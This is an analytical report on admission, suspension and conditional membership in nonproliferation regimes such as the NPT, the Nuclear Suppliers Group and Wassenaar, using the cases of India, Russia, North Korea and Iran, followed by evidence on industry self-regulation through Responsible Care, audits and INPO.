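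### The 2008 exemption

In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India kept its weapons and continued to produce material for them. It placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. The group's members could now sell India fuel and reactors, although India was not a member.

The exemption gave India most of the practical benefit of membership. Suppose membership was worth 10 to India, with 8 from nuclear trade and 2 from a vote and status. Before the exemption, India would have accepted reforms with a burden of up to 10 in return for guaranteed membership, but afterwards it would accept a burden of only up to 2. These invented numbers illustrate why members should decide what they want from a candidate before giving it most of the reward. In 2008 they settled for safeguards on some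 reactors and a promise not to test, without requiring India to sign the test ban treaty or stop making material for bombs.

India was slow to benefit from some of this trade because of one of its own laws. ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026) describes how a 2010 act kept foreign companies away by making equipment suppliers liable for nuclear accidents. India has since eased that law, and it plans to raise its nuclear capacity from 8.78 gigawatts to 100 by 2047. The head of the American nuclear industry's trade association had recently led a delegation of twenty to India to look for business. Companies in the supplier countries that have contracts to protect are likely to oppose any attempt to withdraw India's exemption.

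Nuclear fuel is also becoming easier for India to obtain. Mukherji (2026), in *Can Australian uranium fuel India’s nuclear future without sparking arms race?*, reports on a new deal that gives India access to the world's largest known uranium reserves for peaceful use. Even if safeguards keep the imported uranium out of weapons, it can free India's limited domestic supply for military use.

### Why three groups admitted India and one has not

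India joined the missile regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. Italy reportedly held up India's application to the missile regime in 2015 because India was prosecuting two Italian marines over the deaths of two fishermen, an objection India could not have resolved by reforming its export controls.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has considered India's application since 2016. China has led the opposition, arguing that members must belong to the NPT and that the group needs a common rule for all candidates outside it. Some other members have also wanted such a rule, partly because Pakistan has applied too. China's objection to members outside the NPT has a basis in the group's published factors for admission, which include compliance with the NPT or an equivalent treaty. Wassenaar also considers a candidate's record on nonproliferation treaties, but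 its members admitted India. China has no vote in Wassenaar or in the other two groups that India has joined.

China can block India because the members admitted China first, but it isn't clear that China is misusing its veto. A member could sincerely believe that admitting a nuclear-armed state from outside the NPT would damage the treaty. But India can reasonably suspect that China is protecting Pakistan and limiting a rival.

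For India, the NPT condition is also close to a test of status rather than conduct. India tested too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so it could join only as a non-nuclear state, by dismantling its arsenal as South Africa did. No Indian government is likely to do that, and further improvements in export controls won't bring India any closer to meeting the condition.

India was still seeking to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in June 2026. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reports a joint statement in which Slovakia expressed support during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Such statements have diplomatic value, but they can't get India in while any member objects. China is still outside the missile regime 22 years after applying.

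### What other states could learn from India

India gained access to civilian nuclear trade while keeping its nuclear weapons, although many other countries had given up the option of such weapons partly to get that access. *Durable institution under fire?* lists fairness as one of four elements that helped the NPT succeed, citing research that states follow rules more consistently when they regard them as fair. It also notes long-standing complaints that the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states creates double standards. India's exemption gave critics another example. It also made it harder for the United States to object to China's reactor sales to Pakistan, since it had itself asked for an exception for a friendly country.

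Some feared that NPT members would copy India, but none left the treaty in the following decade. A government considering this would have had to expect years of sanctions first, and few had India's advantages. India was a large market, and the United States wanted it as a partner as China's power grew.

Because of those advantages, the exemption does little to persuade other states to reform. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, but its record was much worse, because the network run by its scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Other governments could conclude that India got the exemption because of its better record, or because of its size and usefulness to Washington. A candidate that believes the second explanation has little reason to tighten its export controls.

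The suppliers could have reduced this doubt by writing the exemption as a set of conditions open to any state outside the NPT. They might have required a clean export record for a fixed number of years, safeguards on all civilian reactors, a binding promise not to test nuclear weapons, and an end to producing material for them. India might have rejected the last two conditions. But Pakistan would have known what it had to do, and the members would have had a published standard for judging both countries when they applied to join eight years later.

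## What a new member gains and what can be taken back

Admitting a state that existing members doubt is less risky if they can later undo part of the decision. Membership usually brings information, technology, a vote and standing. Some of these may be easier than others to refuse at entry or to withdraw after a breach.

Members of the supplier groups learn a good deal from one another. According to SIPRI, the groups provide forums for licensing officials, technical experts, and enforcement and intelligence officers. If the other members distrust one member, they can share less with it, but they cannot take back what its officials have already learned. *Export Controls Beyond Security*, an issue brief, says Russia has reportedly used the Wassenaar Arrangement's exchanges to collect intelligence.

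Technology is easier to cut off, because each government licenses its own exports. The diplomacy that led to the Wassenaar Arrangement aimed partly to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market, according to NTI. Western governments stopped much of this trade after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although Russia remained a member. Suppliers can also stop sending fuel and spare parts for a reactor they have built, but they can't take back the training of the engineers who run it.

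Standing is the reputation that comes with membership. Croatia's foreign ministry, for example, described the country's Wassenaar membership as evidence of a reliable export control system, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

| Benefit | Can members withhold it at entry? | Can they withdraw it after a breach? |
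|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | Only what they have not yet shared |
| Technology | Yes, through export licences | Fuel, parts and servicing, but not skills |
| Vote | Yes, by offering adherent or observer status | In some treaty bodies, but not in a consensus group if the accused objects |
| Standing | Partly, since even an adherent gains some | Partly, by public criticism or suspension |

### Does technical help lead to weapons programmes?

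Much of the civilian nuclear help that the NPT promises comes through the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, whose projects range from cancer treatment to uranium processing. The programme is also open to IAEA members that never joined the NPT, including India and Pakistan, so it is not purely a reward for renouncing nuclear weapons.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, tested whether nuclear help from the IAEA makes weapons programmes more likely. Earlier studies covered help between governments but left out the IAEA's programme, the most widely available source. Brown and Kaplow separated projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers making and reprocessing reactor fuel, from those with little military value. In the study period, which began in 1972, states that received fuel-cycle help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

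The finding has the same selection problem as the research on treaty membership. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to request fuel-cycle projects, so the help may not have caused its weapons plans. Even so, the result supports treating the two kinds of project differently. A regime can offer radiotherapy equipment and training to a member it distrusts while withholding help with plutonium.

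In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) argues that research of this kind overlooks what the offer of technology has achieved. After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers would help only countries that joined nonproliferation agreements. Gibbons's case studies of governments' decisions to join suggest that the offer persuaded some of them, and that joining made any later weapons programme harder to pursue. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined the NPT partly to obtain Western nuclear technology.

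Both findings could be right, since an offer of help could bring more states into the treaty and also make some members more dangerous. Which effect is larger depends on how many states join because of the offer. Suppose that Fuhrmann and Lupu's annual risks apply (6.65 percent outside the NPT and 1.14 percent inside it), that technical help doubles the risk for members, and that 100 members receive it:

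| Members that joined only because of the offer | States pursuing the bomb in a year, with the offer | Without the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 of 100 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 30 of 100 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

On these assumptions, the offer reduces the total risk if more than about a fifth of the recipients joined because of it. The doubling is invented, and the two rates are averages that may not apply to states attracted by technology. Case studies can show that such states exist, but a regime would have to count them to know whether its offer was worthwhile.

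Civilian help may also do little for a weapons programme. Hymans (2011) argues that international cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons, because it strengthens scientists in their dealings with the state and some use their foreign training and contacts to leave. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* accepts that civilian programmes add technical capacity, but argues that they also attract scrutiny and give a government more to lose from sanctions. It credits much of this to policies that governments adopted because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons. If so, the safety record of civilian help depends on the conditions attached to it and might not last if they were removed.

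### Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The consensus rule that lets one member of a supplier group block a new control also lets a member block its own removal. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains that the Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expulsion. Removing Russia would therefore need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. The others can't add an expulsion procedure without Russia's consent either.

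Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement regard Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a breach of its principles, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. Russia still votes, and SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed new entries on the lists of Wassenaar, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Several major proposals at Wassenaar have failed since 2022.

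Other members responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. In 2024, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway introduced or tightened national controls on advanced technologies, mainly semiconductors and quantum computing. In September 2024, the United States created a licence exception that lets exporters send certain goods without an individual licence to countries with equivalent controls. CSIS counted eleven other countries that had adopted or announced such controls. A country could get easier access to American technology by changing its own law, without needing Russia's vote.

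The European Union's common control list legally has to reflect commitments that its member states have accepted internationally, which normally come from the supplier groups. In May 2025 the member states confirmed that they had accepted commitments outside the groups' consensus decisions, which allowed the European Commission to add quantum computers and very powerful chips that September. *Developments in Global Trade Controls*, a client update from the law firm Shibolet, reports that the United Kingdom adopted the EU's additions in November. A year later the EU extended its controls to some less powerful data-centre chips and more of the equipment used to make advanced chips, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

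Russia's veto therefore delayed the controls and narrowed their coverage, but didn't prevent them. The narrower coverage matters because some large exporters are outside the parallel arrangements. India and Turkey belong to Wassenaar, and Singapore, Taiwan and Israel maintain similar controls without belonging. Many of these governments would adopt a new entry on the Wassenaar list, but each has to decide separately whether to copy a European or American rule. Within the EU's single market, goods can also move freely from a country that controls their export to one that doesn't, and be exported from there.

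The groups still do some of their work. The Wassenaar Arrangement updated its lists at its December 2025 meeting (*Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). In November 2026, the EU adopted changes from the supplier groups that included looser limits on industrial lasers and rechargeable batteries. One of the tighter changes were to the control on machines that make DNA, which now covers those producing continuous chains longer than 500 bases instead of 1,500. It came from the Australia Group, to which Russia doesn't belong. One year's revisions are too few to measure the effect of a veto, but they suggest that members agree more easily on relaxing old controls than on adding new ones.

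In the voting model of sequential admission, the danger comes from states that are reluctant when they enter, but a state's aims can also change after it joins. Russia helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, and no entry test then could have shown what its government would want in 2022. Conditional admission can keep out a state that isn't ready, but only a rule for suspending members protects the others if a state's conduct worsens after it joins.

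### North Korea's path out of the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, after the Soviet Union pressed it to join and offered it power reactors. It should have had a safeguards agreement in force within eighteen months. The IAEA sent it the wrong type of agreement and then allowed another eighteen months, but North Korea missed that deadline too. It first wanted the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea, which the United States did in 1991. The agreement came into force in April 1992.

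North Korea had the standing of a member for more than six years without being inspected. It started a reactor at Yongbyon in 1986 and built a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel. When inspectors arrived in 1992, it told them it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had produced about 90 grams.

The inspectors could check this claim chemically. One form of plutonium slowly turns into another element, americium, which the separation process removes. The amount of americium in a sample therefore shows roughly how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations in different years, so North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two sites where it appeared to have hidden nuclear waste.

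In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to those sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the three months' notice ended. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors watched the frozen plants until December 2002. North Korea expelled them that month, after the United States had accused it of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries had stopped. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

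Satellites could show the reactor at Yongbyon whether or not North Korea belonged to the NPT, but they could not show that the country's plutonium came from several separations. If North Korea had been outside the treaty, inspectors would have had no general right to take the samples that exposed its false declaration. The discovery gave other governments time to negotiate a freeze that kept the known plutonium plants shut for eight years. This was a benefit of open admission, although it came only after inspections began.

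North Korea is also an unusually favourable example of detection. Roberts found in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that it was the only case he examined in which the IAEA detected the violations. A regime with open admission might reduce the initial danger by giving a new member no assistance until its safeguards agreement is in force. This would not have stopped North Korea from using its own reactor, but it would have removed any reward for delaying the agreement.

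Cirincione (2005), in *Enforcing Compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, points out that members may acquire technology that brings them close to a weapon and then leave without penalty, and he proposes tighter terms for withdrawal. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged suppliers to write contracts that let them demand their equipment and material back from a state that leaves the treaty. Such a demand has legal force, but a supplier is unlikely to recover a reactor from a government that is building a bomb.

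The NPT's members have struggled to agree on reforms. Their 2026 review conference ended without a consensus document, even after its chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles (Perry World House, 2026).

### Iran's dispute with the inspectors

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there. Iran's membership gave the IAEA grounds to inspect the sites, and the agency found that Iran had violated its obligations. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions after Iran refused to stop some of its nuclear activities.

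Under a 2015 agreement with six governments, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran continued to comply at first, as the IAEA confirmed, but gradually reduced its compliance as American pressure grew.

Inspectors kept measuring Iran's uranium while Iran exceeded the limits. By the IAEA's count, Iran has 972 pounds (about 441 kilograms) enriched to as much as 60 percent, close to the 90 percent used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said that this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Outsiders would have struggled to measure the stockpile this precisely without access to the plants.

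The figure is now out of date. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors should normally check such highly enriched uranium every month, but they have been unable to verify the stockpile since the attacks. Iran has let them visit the Bushehr power reactor, most recently in September 2026. Shortly before the war, Iran also told them about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Their first visit was due on the day the bombing began, and they have never seen the plant. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

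The IAEA board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2026. On 9 September it voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran could not veto this decision, but Russia and China can each veto action in the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore describes further action there as unlikely. A regime that can find a member in breach by majority vote may still depend on a body where that member's supporters can block punishment.

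In autumn 2026, both Iran and its critics still treated Iran's safeguards obligations as binding. The American ambassador to the IAEA spoke of Iran's legal obligations under the NPT. In November, Iran told the agency it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards when legal and practical conditions allowed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). But it said talks on inspections could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack. The inspectors still have a right of access, but they can't use it at the most important sites.

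Members also give information to a regime. In the same exchange, Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that the IAEA had to keep its work confidential. A government that fears an attack may conclude that inspections will help its enemies choose targets. That fear could discourage candidates under both open and conditional membership, since both rely on candidates or members showing inspectors what they have.

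Defenders of open admission can argue that Iran's membership in the NPT helped to produce two decades of evidence about its nuclear programme. Critics can reply that membership also gave Iran a respectable explanation for enriching uranium, because the treaty protects peaceful nuclear technology and a plant that makes reactor fuel can, with further work, make bomb material. But Iran got important enrichment technology from the A. Q. Khan network in Pakistan, and expelling it from the NPT would not have cut off that source.

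### What it costs to leave a state outside

Israel, India and Pakistan have never accepted general inspections, because they never joined the NPT. The IAEA checks only particular plants and materials there, under separate agreements. Other governments have to estimate the three countries' arsenals largely from intelligence. A regime that turned willing applicants away would have the same difficulty assessing them, unless it persuaded them to accept inspections without membership.

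A state outside a regime can also buy from suppliers with looser conditions, and the more such alternatives it has, the less it loses by staying outside. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) warns that these suppliers can offer services for making or handling nuclear fuel without the strict conditions the United States demands. Egypt now buys its nuclear technology from Russia and China and has not accepted the IAEA's optional agreement for wider inspections. Supplier groups have a similar problem with dual-use goods. CSIS reports that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce stringent export controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight.

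A long wait may also reduce a candidate's interest in joining. SIPRI says China became less interested in the Australia Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the missile regime after its applications to all three stalled. Since 2023 China has placed controls on critical minerals and related technologies that go far beyond the groups' lists. It has used these controls to retaliate against American restrictions and to pressure Japan and European companies.

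SIPRI suggests reviewing China's applications as one way to bring the country's controls closer to the common lists, but admits this might not work. The long exclusion may have left China with less reason to follow the groups' practice, but American chip restrictions and tariffs explain its retaliation more directly. Full membership would give China a veto in three more bodies that already have trouble reaching consensus. Inviting its officials to technical meetings would be less risky.

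### Granting and withdrawing membership in parts

Adherents follow a regime's rules without having a vote in it. Montenegro has tried for ten years to join the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its government says that it has met all the formal conditions and that Russia has been obstructing new admissions. A military analyst interviewed by Radio Free Europe agreed that the country already acts in line with the arrangement. Adherent status is a weak incentive for a candidate that hopes to become a full member if another state can block its admission indefinitely.

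Staged entry gives a candidate more of the benefits of membership as it makes more progress. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, made India an observer in 2006. India strengthened its money-laundering law in 2009, the year assessors visited, and became a full member in 2010. It also promised further changes, which the other members kept reviewing after it joined. The task force can publicly list countries with weak controls, which may make banks more cautious about dealing with them. Supplier groups have no comparable penalty to keep a new member reforming.

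Stages also work badly if most of the reward comes early. Suppose a candidate must take four steps, each with a burden of 2, for benefits worth 10 in total. If each step brings a benefit of 2.5, the candidate gains most by taking all four. If the first brings 7 and the others 1 each, it gains most by stopping after the first. India's exemption in 2008 had a similar weakness.

A regime can also release benefits only after inspectors confirm each change. Under the 2015 agreement with Iran, the main nuclear sanctions were lifted in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed thousands of centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. But nobody could guarantee that the United States would keep its side of the bargain, and its withdrawal in 2018 gave other governments reason to doubt that a promised benefit would outlast a change of president.

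The EU offers a smaller reward, restored access, to organisations it has placed under export restrictions. In November 2026 it removed one from its list because the organisation had stopped the conduct concerned and given "credible assurances" that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted*. Restoring access gives others on the list a reason to change. But an assurance about future trade is only a promise, so officials have to keep watching the organisation after they remove it.

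Suspension by majority vote keeps a member from blocking action against itself. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and later used chemical weapons again. In April 2021 the other members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote and hold office. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast, so Syria and its supporters could not block it. Syria remained bound by the convention and subject to inspection. But the vote came years after the attacks, and Bashar al-Assad's government had still not fully accounted for its weapons when it fell in 2024.

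Members can also withhold influence from a state without suspending it. An elected council of 41 states oversees the work of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Russia lost its seat in 2023 with 65 votes, one fewer than it needed, and then received 56 votes in 2024 and 51 in 2025, according to *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat* by the Russian state agency TASS. In November 2026 it received 46, while Poland received 117 and Estonia 111, according to the Ukrainian agency Interfax-Ukraine. Russia still belongs to the convention and remains subject to inspection, but it no longer helps to supervise the inspectors. This approach depends on most members agreeing about the offender, so a popular offender could keep its seat.

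The 2015 agreement with Iran also contained a way around the Security Council veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing continued relief, and no other member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions came back despite opposition from Russia and China, which rejected the result. The sanctions have not brought inspectors back to the bombed sites.

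A supplier group could adapt this rule by making a member's vote lapse after a formal complaint unless the other members agreed to restore it. This would protect the group from a member that changed after joining, but it would also let rivals bring complaints for political reasons. To limit that, the group might require several members to complain together. The existing groups would need consensus to adopt the rule, and Russia would have strong reasons to refuse. The founders of a new group could include it in the terms of entry.

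## When the members are firms

A company can usually join an industry body with only its chief executive's signature, much as AI companies have signed voluntary safety commitments, and it can usually leave as easily. It may join to win customers, calm the public or persuade legislators that new laws are unnecessary, and it may achieve all of this without changing how it runs its plants. Companies also lobby the governments that regulate them, so they can help bring a country into a treaty or keep it out.

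Most of the evidence on entry rules for firms concerns pollution and accidents in the American chemical industry. This setting is very different from weapons, but it lets researchers measure the conduct of non-members as well as members, because larger chemical plants must report their toxic emissions every year whether or not their owners have joined any scheme. Such measurement is much harder with secret weapons programmes.

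### Responsible Care and the firms it attracted

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry polls in which favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people living near a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt.

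The codes contained more than a hundred management practices but no limits on pollution. Admission was open, with no inspections afterwards. Each company chose its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A company could meet the demand for "ongoing reduction" of waste by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

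A body whose members are firms is exposed to adverse selection, meaning that its terms attract the members it least wants. Treaty screening mostly brings in governments that were already willing to comply, but an industry body can attract the companies with the worst records, because they have the most use for a respectable label.

Suppose that the label is worth 5 to a heavy polluter, that dues are 1, and that cleaning up would cost 8:

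- If nobody inspects members, the firm joins, changes nothing and gains 4.
- If inspectors catch three in four such firms and the association quietly drops them, the label is worth only 1.25 on average. That still covers the dues, so the firm joins.
- If the association also publishes the names of those it drops, at a cost of 3 to each, the firm would lose 2 on average by joining. It stays out.

The firm doesn't clean up in any of these cases, because cleaning up costs more than the label is worth. A stricter rule protects the association's reputation, but the pollution continues unless firms outside the association also face a penalty.

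### What members did after joining

King and Lenox tested for adverse selection with emissions reports from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

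Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. About 8.6 percent of the companies belonged in 1990, and the coefficients imply that a company with that average chance of belonging would have had about a 12 percent chance if its plants had been one standard deviation dirtier. Larger and better-known companies were also more likely to join. They suffered most from the industry's bad reputation, so they had good reason to want the programme to succeed. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* likewise favours the explanation that firms join to keep a useful institution alive, rather than to get benefits reserved for members.

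Members then improved more slowly than comparable non-members. The annual gap was small, at 0.045 on a scale where a year's change had a standard deviation of about 0.40. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, they could no longer distinguish the gap from zero, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

After Responsible Care began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also consider the possibility that members reported their emissions more carefully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were improving, but apparently not as a result of membership.

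Lenox and Nash (2003) compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes and linked the entry of poor performers to the lack of explicit penalties. This link is tentative because the comparison covers only four programmes in different industries.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that King and Lenox's main comparison doesn't correct for companies' reasons for joining. They also distrust some of its output data, because a plant whose production fell by a fifth was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8 but might report 8 or 80.

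Their own method uses conditions at a company's other plants. If Dow Chemical faces strong local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join Responsible Care, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey should not directly change emissions in Louisiana, so any difference there is better evidence of membership's effect. The method fails if Dow takes cleaner methods from one plant to the other, or moves its dirtiest production to wherever the pressure is weakest.

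An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no average reduction in pollution intensity (emissions relative to a plant's size). In some of its estimates, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity was 7 to 9 percent higher than that of equivalent non-members. The published version covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of progress. Because the estimate changed a good deal between versions, it is safer to conclude that membership did not reduce pollution than that it raised pollution by a particular amount.

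The same two researchers found a better result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again correcting for companies' reasons for joining, and found that the programme reduced members' accidents. The association may therefore have helped its members avoid explosions and leaks even though it failed to reduce pollution.

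One explanation is that accidents are expensive for the company that has them. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the industry's accident losses at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A company therefore has reason to follow other members' advice on preventing accidents even if nobody enforces it, but it may gain nothing from cutting legal emissions.

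An accident at one company also hurts others. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that in the chemical industry this harm grew after a major crisis and shrank once the companies formed a self-regulatory body. The companies got some of the protection they wanted, but that protection could also weaken the pressure on a careless member, because its mistakes no longer hurt the others as much.

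### Adding outside audits

The association gradually tightened its oversight. From 1996 it told a committee of its board which companies were lagging, and in 2000 it decided to rank its 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them. Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, reports that some companies resigned under this pressure, though the association said it had expelled nobody. When reporters asked about King and Lenox's findings in 2002, a spokesman for the programme said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

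Outside certification became compulsory for all members in 2005, so researchers could compare results before and after. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest effect on them would be hard to detect. Still, these results suggest that the programme lacked more than outside audits.

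What the auditors examine probably matters. In the voluntary reviews that preceded certification, a team checked that a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but didn't judge whether the plan worked. The company owned the team's report and decided who could read it. Such an audit can reveal missing paperwork without giving neighbours, customers or regulators any new reason to press a company to pollute less.

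ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also relies on audits of this kind. A site must have an environmental policy, set targets, train its staff and review its results, and most sites hire an outside auditor to certify that they do. The standard sets no limit on emissions, but Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that certified sites cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. They studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act classes as major sources of pollution, and accounted for each site's earlier emissions, its record of obeying the law and its decision to seek certification.

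This does not directly contradict the research on Responsible Care. Potoski and Prakash compared audited sites with sites outside the standard, while the later studies examined the effect of auditing companies that already belonged to a programme. Selection may also remain a problem, since the managers of a site that volunteers for an audit may already have meant to improve it. Chemical companies may also have already made their cheapest reductions by 2005.

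Customers can make certification matter more. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that they would require their direct suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification. The chemical association tried to persuade the carmakers that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford doubted its verification procedures and insisted on an independent audit. A supplier that failed to get the certificate risked losing its contracts, a much heavier penalty than being embarrassed in front of other firms at a trade association meeting.

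Similar pressure produced a stricter code among chemical distributors, the companies that store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, and the distributors grew tired of separate audits by each manufacturer. The National Association of Chemical Distributors began with self-assessment and suspended several companies that missed the first deadline in 1992, all of which later met the requirements and rejoined. The association expelled three others in 1995 for refusing to have their policies reviewed, and nine more after it voted in 1998 to require on-site audits.

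The companies that returned after suspension changed their conduct to get back in, which is a small success for conditional membership. But the association never published the names of those it expelled, so manufacturers had to find out for themselves who had been expelled. When Nash was writing, nobody had yet measured whether the code led to fewer spills. She noted that manufacturers seemed more willing to police the companies they traded with than one another.

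### Why every nuclear operator joined one body

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no problem of adverse selection among American operators because all of them belong. Its system works in five steps:

1. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States is a member, whatever its record.
2. About every two years, a team of the institute's staff and engineers on loan from other operators visits each plant and watches people at work.
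3. The team reports its findings to the plant's managers, and the institute rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
4. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with those of other companies. The operators' mutual insurance company requires membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
5. If an operator ignores serious problems, the institute can alert the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

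When King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice passed its own assessment to the NRC, which then carried out inspections and in one case ordered a plant to shut. The institute can also bypass a plant's managers. After the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, the institute told the owner's board that the company's management was inadequate. The company's top two executives soon left.

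Universal membership suits this industry because a bad operator is just as dangerous outside the institute. Excluding one would have protected the institute's reputation but not the other operators. After Three Mile Island, they expected another serious accident anywhere to threaten the whole industry. Federal law also makes them share the cost of an accident. If the damage exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a fixed sum per reactor. A well-run company therefore has a direct financial interest in how the worst-run companies train their staff.

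The industry also had advantages that few others share. King and Lenox, drawing on Joseph Rees's history of the institute, point out that the nuclear power industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry and that regulation limited competition between them. A power company that spent more on training could often recover the money through the prices its regulators approved, and it didn't lose customers to a cheaper rival. It also had little reason to hide good safety methods from other operators.

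Rees judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, but this is hard to test. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that when almost every firm in an industry joins a programme at the same time, no outsiders remain for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and reactor operators gained experience, both of which could also have reduced the risk. The institute and the NRC both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel over several years.

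Without the NRC, the institute would probably lose much of its power. The companies would still share the cost of accidents and fear public anger, but that would do little to restrain a company in financial trouble that hopes to put off repairs for another year. Insurance could partly replace the regulator, since operators would struggle to borrow without it. But the insurer's power also depends partly on the NRC, which requires operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up a damaged reactor and can revoke their licences if they break its conditions. Chemical companies can often keep trading without insurance.

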